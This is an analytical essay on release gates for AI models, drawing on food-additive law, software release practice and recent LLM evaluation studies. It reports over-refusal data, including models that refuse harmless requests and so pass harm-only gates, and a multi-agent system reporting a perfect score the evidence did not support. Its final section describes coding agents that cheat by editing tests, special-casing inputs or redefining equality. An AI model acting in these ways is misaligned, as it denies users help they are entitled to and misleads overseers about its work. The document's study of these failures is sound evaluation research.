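A release gate can leave users worse off even when its test is sound and the company applies it honestly. When the gate blocks an update, the old version stays in service, and a rule that applies only to the new version does not account for the old one's faults.

### When the blocked version is the better one

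Suppose a company allows failures on harm B in at most 0.15% of conversations and has set no limit for harm A:

| Version | Fails on harm A | Fails on harm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Candidate | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The gate blocks the candidate, so users keep a model that fails three times as often. At ten million conversations a day, a two-week delay to fix the candidate causes about two million extra failures.

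That total counts every failure as equally bad, and a supporter of the gate can fairly object that some serious harms are worse than others. The candidate prevents 15 failures on harm A for each one it adds on harm B, so blocking it does more good than harm if a failure on B is more than 15 times as bad. Most people would keep the block if A is a wrong answer about tax and B is encouraging suicide, but they would want the update if A is a wrong dose of medicine and B is swearing.

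Adding a limit of 1% for harm A wouldn't solve the problem. Both versions would then fail, the incumbent on A and the candidate on B, and the incumbent would stay because a release gate stops only new versions. The company also needs a rule for an incumbent that fails the standard. It could withdraw the model, or it could run whichever version does less harm, weighted by severity, and set a deadline for fixing the remaining fault. The second option trades one harm against another but still gives no credit for capability. The company would have to use this exception rarely, because repeated small increases in B would add up, just as they do when a gate allows each version to be slightly worse than the last.

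### The Delaney Clause

American food law is the best-documented case of this problem. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, in any amount and regardless of its benefits. The FDA had recently allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney wanted the door to such chemicals "slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that nobody could yet determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a limit of zero was reasonable at the time.

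The clause covered only part of the food supply. For raw crops, regulators weighed a pesticide's risks against its benefits. If processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the residue counted as an additive and the clause applied. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which set the limits, would then also refuse to approve the pesticide for the raw crop.

The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) estimated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides in the American diet and found that about 90% of it came from uses approved before 1978. EPA had used the clause to turn away new pesticides that were weak carcinogens, but it had never used the clause to withdraw an old approval, in most cases because it lacked good enough data. The older, more dangerous products therefore stayed on the market, even though the same lack of data would have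 counted against a new pesticide.

The council's committee then estimated how much of the risk four different rules would remove:

| Cancer risk allowed | Foods that can trigger a ban | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% |
| None | Processed only | 55% |
| Up to 1 in a million | All | 98% |
| Up to 1 in a million | Processed only | 35% |

Coverage affected how much risk a rule removed more than strictness did. At either level of strictness, a rule for all foods removed far more risk than one that only processed foods could trigger. This is why, in the two middle rows of the table, the rule that tolerated a tiny risk protected people better than the one that forbade all risk. The advantage of the 1-in-a-million limit was that it removed nearly all the risk while withdrawing only 32% of the approvals for these pesticides. None of the four rules weighed benefits, so the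 looser limit was just as non-compensatory as the ban.

These figures are rough. The committee assumed every food carried the maximum legal residue, warned that some of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and left out what farmers would use instead. For fungicides, it found that withdrawing one product at a time could increase the total risk, because farmers might switch to a riskier one. In *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, Osteen makes the same objection to any rule that considers only a product's own risk, since such a rule prevents regulators from comparing the product with its alternatives.

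In October 1988, EPA tried to fix the problem by reinterpreting the clause to allow carcinogenic residues in processed food if the risk was negligible. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, that generally meant a lifetime risk of no more than 1 in a million. Under this interpretation, EPA kept its approvals for four pesticides that it had found to cause cancer. Opponents sued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against EPA in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The judges found the clause "clear and mandatory", with no exception for small risks. EPA had cited the committee's findings to argue that its approach was more sensible, but the court answered that only Congress could change the law.

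Congress did so for pesticides in the Food Quality Protection Act, signed on August 3, 1996. The act brought all of EPA's limits for pesticides in food under one section of the law, with a new safety standard. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, a summary by the environmental advocacy group EWG, describes the standard as a single health-based one for all foods, with strict protection for children. Congress gave up the limit of zero and closed the gap between raw and processed food. According to EWG, a rival bill backed by industry would have made EPA balance public health against the economic benefits to pesticide users, but Congress didn't adopt that general trade-off.

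The clause still applies to other additives and to food colours. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence doesn't support claims of a risk to people. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Ban* notes that the agency had already stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, but had left its 1969 approval for food in place. As JD Supra's *The Changing Landscape of U.S. Food Additive Regulation* explains, the FDA generally doesn't have to review old approvals. It acted on Red No. 3 only after outsiders petitioned it in 2022.

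AI companies can avoid much of this more easily than food regulators could. Testing an old pesticide for cancer takes years of animal studies, while a company can usually run its newest safety tests on its current model in the same week as on the candidate. If it does this and publishes both results, anyone can see how safe the current model, which stays in service if the gate blocks the candidate, is on the same tests.

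### How a model can pass by refusing

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it passes any gate that counts only harmful answers. Researchers use the term *over-refusal* for refusing harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look dangerous:

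| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon, Qwen and Llama all pass a gate that limits unsafe answers to 0.5%. A company that then chose the safest of the three would pick Falcon, which refuses about 12 times as many harmless requests as Qwen. Airavata refuses two in five harmless requests and still gives many unsafe answers, so frequent refusal is not good evidence of safety.

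Across all 21 models in the study, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). But developers trained these models differently, and for a given model, a stricter filter will normally catch more harmless requests too, so the result doesn't show that a developer can reduce one rate without affecting the other. The models are also well behind today's best, and the study's two automated judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were unsafe.

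Over-refusal affects some people more than others. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Bias tests can miss such differences if they rate only the content of answers, a limitation that *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) names in its title. If a model answers a question about one nationality but refuses to answer about another, such a test has nothing to rate for the second.

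*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public collections and found that they score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests. But on the harder prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, the safety classifiers around Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of requests, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Testing the model without its classifiers would have missed about three quarters of these refusals.

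### Where the false alarms fall

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on specialist questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Mistakes like these barely change the overall false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is about advanced chemistry, wrongly blocking 26% of them adds less than 0.03 percentage points, but a chemist would find the product close to unusable. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attack generally made fewer of these mistakes, so money and computing power can reduce the problem.

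Biologists face something similar. For *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused to engage:

| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A gate that measured only toxin detection would slightly favour Sonnet 5 over Opus 4.8, although Sonnet refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Haiku rejected only one harmless sequence, and did so because of invalid codes rather than any hazard, but it flagged no toxins. A gate therefore needs to measure both toxin detection and refusals of harmless sequences.

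The obvious remedy is a second gate that limits over-refusal, with separate results for groups such as chemists. It will block some models that the first gate would pass, and over-refusal is hard to measure. Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 for critical opinions about kinds of real institutions. The model gave one 29% of the time when asked directly, but 66% of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version of the same request. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less likely to answer after refusing the more extreme version. A test made of single questions can therefore misrepresent how often a model refuses in conversation.

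A model can also pass an over-refusal gate by giving a vague answer instead of refusing outright. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for being helpful and for not refusing harmless requests. The second point on the paper's five-point scale for grading refusals covers both an answer that leaves out key details and a refusal that offers a useful alternative. These are very different outcomes for a user, and a gate that scored them the same would give engineers little reason to prefer the useful one.

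### OpenAI's move to safe completions

A better solution is to change how the model handles risky requests. OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes its newer method, which judges the answer instead. Training penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards the model for helping directly or suggesting a safer alternative. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas, the model can say which ones to keep apart without explaining how to maximize the gas.

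OpenAI compared the method with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which used the method, with the earlier model o3. It found that the method was safer on requests that could have good or bad uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and was much more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are the better evidence. Jordan's results also suggest that a safe answer is often available. When 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, were changed to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263.

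Safe completions are harder to test than refusals because a grader can easily recognize a refusal but needs expert knowledge to judge whether a partial answer about chemistry reveals too much. Failure rates also don't measure severity, so a gate can block a model that gives a slightly careless detail in 2% of tests and pass one that gives complete instructions for a weapon in 1%. Separate limits for severe and minor failures would prevent this.

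Models will still refuse some requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests a model should and shouldn't fulfil, but steers refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. Continuing to refuse the most dangerous requests seems wise, because an attacker could otherwise try to assemble a full answer from several partial ones.

### Harms that no gate covers

Gates give engineers no reason to exceed the pass mark or to work on harms that have no gate. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem. If people divide their effort among several tasks and their employer rewards only the measurable ones, stronger rewards can draw effort away from the rest.

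For AI, the claim that companies stop improving at the pass mark still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate of 49%, against xAI's limit of 50%, fits the claim, but it is one result. OpenAI greatly reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 without publishing a score that would have blocked the release, which is evidence that companies improve without a gate. Customers and bad publicity can give them a reason to keep improving. A proper test would check whether many models' scores cluster just inside their limits, but companies publish too few limits for that.

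The evidence that gates divert effort is somewhat better, though it comes mainly from outside AI. The National Research Council found that the Delaney Clause had led EPA to put considerable resources into long assessments of whether a pesticide caused cancer and whether a risk was zero or just too small to detect. Yet about 80% of the estimated risk came from ten pesticides on 15 foods, and 45% came from foods the clause didn't cover. Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic neglected less glamorous security work is a similar account from inside an AI company. Neither source measured how much harm the diverted effort would have prevented.

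A strict gate might encourage companies to invent safer products, which would offset some of these drawbacks. The National Research Council looked for this effect in pesticides but found no studies of how rules on carcinogens affected innovation. The nearest evidence was a study of the drug industry by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, who found that stricter regulation had produced innovation only in methods of compliance, such as better equipment for detecting residues. Anthropic's work on classifiers is a more encouraging example from AI, because a gate led to protection that also works outside the test.

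Harms can also go unnoticed inside a category that has a gate. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models generally protected prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. One model, Airavata, gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the worst result for any group in any model. An overall score can therefore hide a neglected group, though the study doesn't show that a gate caused the neglect. To find such gaps, a company needs to break down its results by group and keep some testing time for problems it doesn't already test for, including those that users report.

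### Why strict gates may still be worth the cost

Defenders of strict gates can accept all these drawbacks and still argue that case-by-case judgement is worse. A fixed rule should settle disputes faster, because people need to agree only on whether the model passed. It should also withstand commercial pressure better, and it lets outsiders see when a company has neglected a problem. The history of the Delaney Clause gives some evidence on each claim.

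The record on speed is poor. The opponents of the four pesticides petitioned EPA in May 1989 and won in court more than three years later. GAO found that after the ruling, EPA had proposed withdrawing the approvals for processed food but had not yet withdrawn those for the raw crops. Once benefits could no longer be considered, people argued about whether a substance was a carcinogen and which foods the clause covered. A gate with a numerical limit and a test that takes a day should be faster, but a company can still argue about what counts as a failure.

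The clause did better at resisting pressure. EPA couldn't introduce an exception for small risks, even with the support of a respected scientific study, because the Ninth Circuit concluded that Congress had intended the rule to be rigid. The rigidity that protected the rule also blocked a change that might have made food safer. Congress could still intervene, as it did after the FDA moved in 1977 to ban the popular sweetener saccharin because of tests on rats. Congress stopped the agency for 18 months, and the House passed its bill by 375 votes to 23.

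The claim about visibility has the strongest support. Anyone could compare the clause with the published evidence and ask the government to act, as the petitioners did over Red No. 3. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) reports another case from November 2026, when the FDA withdrew its approval of methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables after environmental and health groups filed a petition. The groups had to show only that the chemical caused cancer in animals. Under a rule that called for weighing all the evidence, the agency could have answered that it had already weighed it.

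A strict gate is most useful for severe harms, where a company would be under great pressure to make an exception and outsiders would struggle to challenge its private judgement. For example, no realistic reduction in wrong tax answers would justify doubling the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. For minor faults, a fixed limit can easily do users more harm than good, and the company would do better to compare the total harm from the candidate model with that from the current one.

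## Release gates in software engineering

Software companies have used release gates for decades, and a large company may put thousands of changes a day through them. These companies therefore have a much longer record than AI companies of what happens to gates in routine use.

### From a code change to every user

Suppose an engineer at an online shop changes how the checkout page calculates discounts. Before the change can join the company's shared code, a server runs quick tests and a colleague reviews the code. After the merge, a larger and slower suite tests the combined code. The company then gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, which engineers call a *canary release*. Monitoring software compares its errors and delays with those of the old version over the same hours. If the two look alike, the company moves to 10% of users, then half, then everyone. If they don't, it restores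 the old version, which is called a *rollback*.

Companies differ in the details, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | What blocks the change | Who can usually override |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | A failed required test, or no approval from a colleague | An administrator of the shared code |
| Full test suite | A new failure, which holds up the next release | The engineer in charge of the release |
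| Canary release | More errors or delays than the old version | The engineer on call |
| Wider rollout | The same signals at each step | The engineer on call, or a senior manager during a freeze |

Required tests are non-compensatory release gates. If a change makes the checkout page twice as fast but breaks a required test, it can't merge without an override.

A canary release needs a large enough sample. If failures double from 0.1% to 0.2% of requests, the difference could be due to chance after 10,000 requests to each version, but almost certainly not after 100,000.

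Wrongly passing a release also does much less harm when a software team can roll it back, so the team can accept weaker tests before release. But a canary release catches only the problems that monitoring records, and monitoring can easily record a crash but not distinguish a flattering answer from any other. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, for example, looked better in its trial because users liked it.

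### Tests that fail at random

A *flaky* test can both pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on a slow network or on two parts of a program finishing in a particular order. Google reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Its engineers had put a lot of effort into repairs, but new flakiness appeared about as fast as they removed it.

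Tests that fail at random, even rarely, can make most alarms false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on every change, and 160 of them each fail at random once in 1,000 runs. About 15% of sound changes will then fail at least one test. If 2% of changes break something and the tests catch them all, 1,000 changes will produce 20 real alarms and about 145 false ones, so an engineer who assumes that every alarm is false will be right about seven times out of eight.

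*A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that developers lose trust in flaky test suites, ignore the results and merge changes that contain real failures. The gate is still formally in place, but failing it no longer prevents a merge.

Most teams respond to a flaky test by rerunning it, which can let a real but intermittent fault go undetected. Reruns also use between 2% and 16% of Google's testing resources. Some teams skip the test until someone repairs it, which RWX's *Strategies for Handling Flaky Tests* equates with deleting it. Others *quarantine* it, so that it still runs but can't block a release. Quarantine is the better choice because the team keeps the results and can notice if the test starts to fail every time. But it also waives the test for every future change, so it should have an end date and a named person responsible for the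 repair.

The most realistic tests tend to be the least reliable. When Google grouped its tests by the size of the test program, size accounted for 82% of the variation in flakiness between groups. Large tests that exercise a whole system are closer to real use than small ones, so a team that removes its flakiest tests may lose its most realistic ones. AI companies are likely to face the same problem with long conversations and agent tasks, where the model's randomness adds to that of the surrounding software.

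### Tests that check very little

Many companies also require tests to run a minimum share of a program's lines, such as 80%. This share is called *coverage*. Measuring it shows which code the tests never reach, but a line can run without any test checking its result.

An engineer could write a test for the checkout page that calculates the discount on a £50 order but doesn't check the result. The test would run every line of the discount code, so coverage of that code would be 100%. If someone later typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the shop added the discount to the price, the test would still pass. An engineer who is one percentage point short of the coverage target has a reason to write such a test.

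In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied how well code coverage predicts a test suite's ability to catch faults. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Suites with more coverage caught more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor quality target.

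*Mutation testing*, which plants faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them, is a better check on a test suite than coverage. If a tool changes a plus to a minus in 100 places and the tests detect only 60 of the changes, the team knows that its tests are weak, even if their coverage is high. The method is slow because the tests must be rerun for each fault. Even a suite that does well will find fewer new faults over time, an effect called the pesticide paradox.

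### Approval by a committee

Some companies add a human gate, the *change advisory board*, a committee that approves changes proposed by other teams. In 2019 DORA, a research programme on how companies build and deliver software, found that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure in service. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague on the same team, with automatic tests and monitoring to catch problems the colleague misses.

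*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by three of the researchers, reached a similar result. It found that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate, according to a passage quoted by Kosli, which sells compliance software.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. If each change has an independent 1% chance of breaking something, a release with one change fails 1% of the time and a release with 50 changes fails about 39% of the time. Combining the changes doesn't alter the total number of faults, but when a release fails, engineers have to look for the cause among 50 changes instead of one.

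HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that change review boards in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and that some had never rejected one. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards may work more like flight control, keeping changes from interfering with each other, than like a check on quality.

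A board that approves most proposals may still be useful. If 95% of proposals are sound, a perfect board would approve 95%, and the prospect of review may keep some bad proposals away. DORA's results are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which would hide any benefit. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that better availability was strongly linked to effective change management in general, but not to sending every change to a board. The evidence is therefore mainly against sending every change to a distant committee, regardless of risk.

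For AI, the DORA research is a reason to doubt the value of a committee that sees a summary of the results shortly before launch. It is much weaker evidence against letting an outside body set the pass mark or approve changes to the test, because it concerns approval of individual software changes. Software teams can also rely on colleagues to approve changes partly because they usually find out within hours if a change has failed.

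### The error budget

Google's engineers developed a different kind of gate for online services. They treat risk as a continuum and choose how much of it each service should tolerate, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, because extra reliability costs money and takes engineers away from features that users want. A service with a target of 99.9% may fail on 0.1% of requests, and this allowance is its *error budget*:

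error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

If the service handles ten million requests in four weeks, it is allowed to fail on 10,000 of them. Suppose a faulty release causes 8,000 failures and the next one causes 3,000. The total is then 1,000 over the limit, and releases stop until enough of the failures are more than four weeks old.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a team that has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks to halt all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or about what the policy requires. Another policy, described by Google Cloud, lets reliability engineers block releases once the 30-day error budget is used up and nobody has found the cause. Under both policies, developers who want a release can't exempt themselves.

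While some of the error budget remains, a team can accept a riskier release in return for a useful feature, and two weeks with few failures can offset an afternoon with many. Once the budget is used up, the team can't accept more failures in return for any feature, however valuable. A fixed limit on total expected harm works in much the same way.

Unlike an ordinary pass mark, an error budget also gives engineers a reason to do better than the minimum. In Google Cloud's example, a service with a 99.9% target normally fails on 0.05% of requests, which uses half its error budget. If the engineers cut those background errors to 0.02%, they have 60% more budget left for risky releases.

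But this gate is based on the service's recent past, not the change itself, so it can delay a harmless update because last week's release went badly, or let a dangerous one through because the budget is full. It therefore can't replace tests on the candidate. Stopping releases can also create the same problem as slow committees. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

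The design works best when failures are brief, similar to each other and frequent enough to count. Failed page loads meet these conditions, as do an AI model's refusals of harmless requests. The design is a poor fit for help with a biological weapon, because one failure could be catastrophic and none should be allowed. It is also a poor fit for a chatbot's bad advice about self-harm, because a month without any doesn't make up for a month with many.

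### CrowdStrike's two kinds of update

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

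CrowdStrike had strict gates for its sensor's code. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the code went through several kinds of automatic test and then a staged rollout that began on the company's own machines. But the company also sent out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for, called Rapid Response Content. It classed these files as configuration data, and they had to reach customers quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, which then went out without a staged rollout.

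CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced in February 2024, when the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field held a *wildcard*, which accepts anything, because the sensor then never looked for the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automatic test cases had a wildcard there, as did the first patterns it sent to customers, so several releases went smoothly.

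One of the two patterns CrowdStrike sent out on July 19 required a particular value in field 21. The sensor's list had only 20 values, so the sensor tried to read past the end of it and the computer crashed. The Content Validator had approved the file because it checked the pattern against a written definition that listed 21 fields, without running the pattern in the sensor.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Converge Digest. Withdrawing the file didn't restart machines that had already crashed. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the release.

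The five months of smooth releases had given false reassurance, because none of those releases had used field 21 and so none had tested it. Microsoft's certification didn't help either. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests with the pattern files current on that day, but patterns the company writes later can change what the certified sensor does.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of its list. It now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and tests each new pattern before releasing it in stages. Customers can also choose when to receive new patterns. The staged rollout is probably the most valuable change, because it can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. The sensor crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity, so a first stage of a few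 thousand machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Customers in the later stages, however, wait longer for protection against a new attack.

AI companies can also change a model's system prompt, filters or tools quickly, without training a new model or passing their main release gates. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's system prompt over a weekend to fix a problem that needed a fast response. But if a company's gate applies only to new models, a harmful change to the system prompt could reach every user without going through that gate.

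AI systems can also fail because parts that pass separately don't fit together. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that produced a research package. The evidence in the package supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, but the report gave a perfect score of 100. Every automatic check passed because each one examined only a single file. Liu proposes that a separate program recalculate the decision from the evidence, and that the package pass only if it meets every hard requirement and its quality score is high enough. Liu hasn't yet tested whether the full method works better than existing checks.

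### Planting faults to test a gate

Many companies build products, such as an assistant that sorts customer complaints, on another company's model. They can change a product's instructions or model every week, and they have begun to put those changes through automatic gates. Several studies in 2026 tested such gates on product versions with known faults.

In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tested a release gate on a system that used GPT-4.1 to route support tickets to the right department. The gate combined a weighted score for quality, cost and speed with a hard rule against policy violations, such as asking a customer for a password. Maiorano planted two faults in the model's instructions, one that skewed the routing and one that removed important safety rules, and tried each on two collections of tickets. The gate rejected all four faulty versions.

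Two of those results were easy to detect, because without the safety rules the share of tickets handled within policy fell from 97% to zero in one collection and from 93% to zero in the other. The hardest case was the skewed routing on IT tickets, where compliance fell only from 93.3% to 91.5%, a difference of one violation with about 60 tickets in each test. A gate sensitive enough to block on one extra violation would also block many harmless changes, and Maiorano doesn't report how often this one did.

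The same study includes an ordinary revision to the system's instructions that made it faster and, for IT tickets, slightly more accurate. The revision also lowered compliance with policy by about eight points in both collections, as much as one of the planted faults that the gate had rejected. Maiorano discusses the gains in speed and accuracy but gives no gate decision for this revision. It shows that the kind of change a non-compensatory gate is meant to stop can arise in ordinary development.

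Another weakness of the weighted score is that it leaves out missing measures and divides by the remaining weights. A planned measure of answer relevance had no value in any run, so the scores were calculated without it. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a bad design. On IT tickets, a simple word-counting program chose the right department 88% of the time, compared with about 40% for GPT-4.1.

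Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, also measured false alarms. Their gate is for systems that look up documents before they answer. It can promote a version, block it, send it to a person for review, or report that the evidence is too thin to judge. When it compares a new version B with an old version A, it calculates:

risk = probability that B's pass rate is more than 3 points below A's, given the test results

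In its stricter setting, the gate blocks B if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to a person if it is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise promotes it. The researchers simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of several test sizes, with a new version that was 5 points worse, equally good or 5 points better:

| True change and test size | Promoted | Sent to a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
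| 5 points worse, 20 cases | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse, 200 cases | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| No change, 20 cases | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| No change, 200 cases | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better, 200 cases | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even with 200 cases, the gate promoted more than one in five of the worse versions. A naive rule, which promotes B if its measured score is no more than 3 points below A's, promoted 29.3% of them. The gate's more careful statistics therefore helped, but less than one might hope, and they produced more false alarms. At its milder setting, the gate sometimes promoted at least as many bad versions as the naive rule. Many business tests have only a few dozen cases, which is too few for any formula to extract much information.

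The simulation also assumed that the system had judged every answer correctly. In practice, the judge is often another language model. Zeloni and colleagues tested two such judges on 1,200 answers, measuring how often each rated a well-supported answer above an unsupported one. Guessing would score 50%. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 60%, although its output was always in the right format and its explanations sounded plausible. GPT-4o scored 78% overall, but only 62% on legal contracts. A company therefore needs to compare its judge's ratings with human labels from its own field before using them to block or pass a release.

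### A gate with a changing question bank

A gate can also try to keep up with the product. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing assistant through four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The team ran a bank of questions on each new version and added questions when users found problems or a version failed. The bank grew from 59 to 133. Every version had to reach five pass marks:

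| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% |
| Context kept across a conversation | 90% |
| Slowest 5% of answers | Start at under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% |
| Answers that cite evidence where they should | 80% |

The rule promotes a version that reaches all five pass marks, rolls back a version if any measure falls below 70% of its pass mark, and holds anything in between for engineers to examine. Because the same 70% applies to every measure, including safety, a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would still be above the rollback line of 66.5%, and the engineers could decide to release it.

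Of 38 runs, 36 ended in promotion, two in rollback and none in a hold. Both rollbacks came at the very start, when only half of the relevant answers cited evidence. Both versions would have passed without the evidence measure, but removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision.

This may be because the safety scores ranged only from 96% to 100% and, over more than 20 releases, changed only when the team changed the questions. Every run with the same number of questions had the same score: 97% with 59 questions, 98% with 88 and 96% with 106. The results don't show whether the releases had no effect on safety or the test couldn't detect one.

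Maiorano argues that the growing question bank prevented the team from fitting the system to the test, because the task completion rate fell slightly as the questions became harder. That is fair evidence that nobody was choosing easy questions. But the rate never fell below 91.5%, and the pass mark was 80%, so the results give little evidence of whether the gate could catch a moderate decline. No promoted version later had to be rolled back, but the same gate was used to determine whether a rollback was needed.

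### One pass mark and 13 levels

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted score and gates to give AI agents from zero to seven stripes. Language models read an agent's code and documentation and rate it from 0 to 3 on each of 40 abilities and safeguards, such as whether a run can go on without limit. The weighted score sets how many stripes the agent could earn, and the gates can lower that number. If any of up to six safety items scores below 2 ("adequate"), the agent gets at most one stripe.

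The researchers rated 30 public agents, and 20 received one stripe. When they lowered the safety pass mark from 2 to 1 ("basic"), 13 of the 30 agents changed level, and the number with two stripes rose from one to 14. At most one agent changed level in each of 2,000 random variations of the weights and other scoring settings. When the researchers also varied the pass marks, ten agents changed level in a typical variation.

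In a system with hard gates, the pass marks may matter more than the weights people argue about. Naik and colleagues set the pass marks by their own judgement and acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the levels with the harm that agents cause. They also disclose that they changed a rule after seeing the first results, and that the change moved nine agents down to zero stripes. Three of the software kits in the sample fell short on safety only because a protection they offered, such as a limit on the number of steps, was left switched off. Whether those kits deserve one stripe or two depends on what the rating is for, and more precise measurement won't settle it.

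The evidence affected the ratings as much as the pass mark did. When new judges read the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when they read a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 did. Twelve of the 30 levels were uncertain because the judges hadn't seen a file they needed. Such ratings can help a developer find missing safeguards, but they aren't yet stable enough to base a release decision on.

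### Coding agents that game their tests

All these gates rely on whoever wrote the code wanting it to work. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, sometimes aim only to pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often they do this by altering the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that returns 4 while the test requires 5. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

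GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Some agents edited the test files, and some wrote code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Others redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents also use tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them prevents the crudest form of cheating. Giving agents a way to stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating on another version from 54% to 9%.

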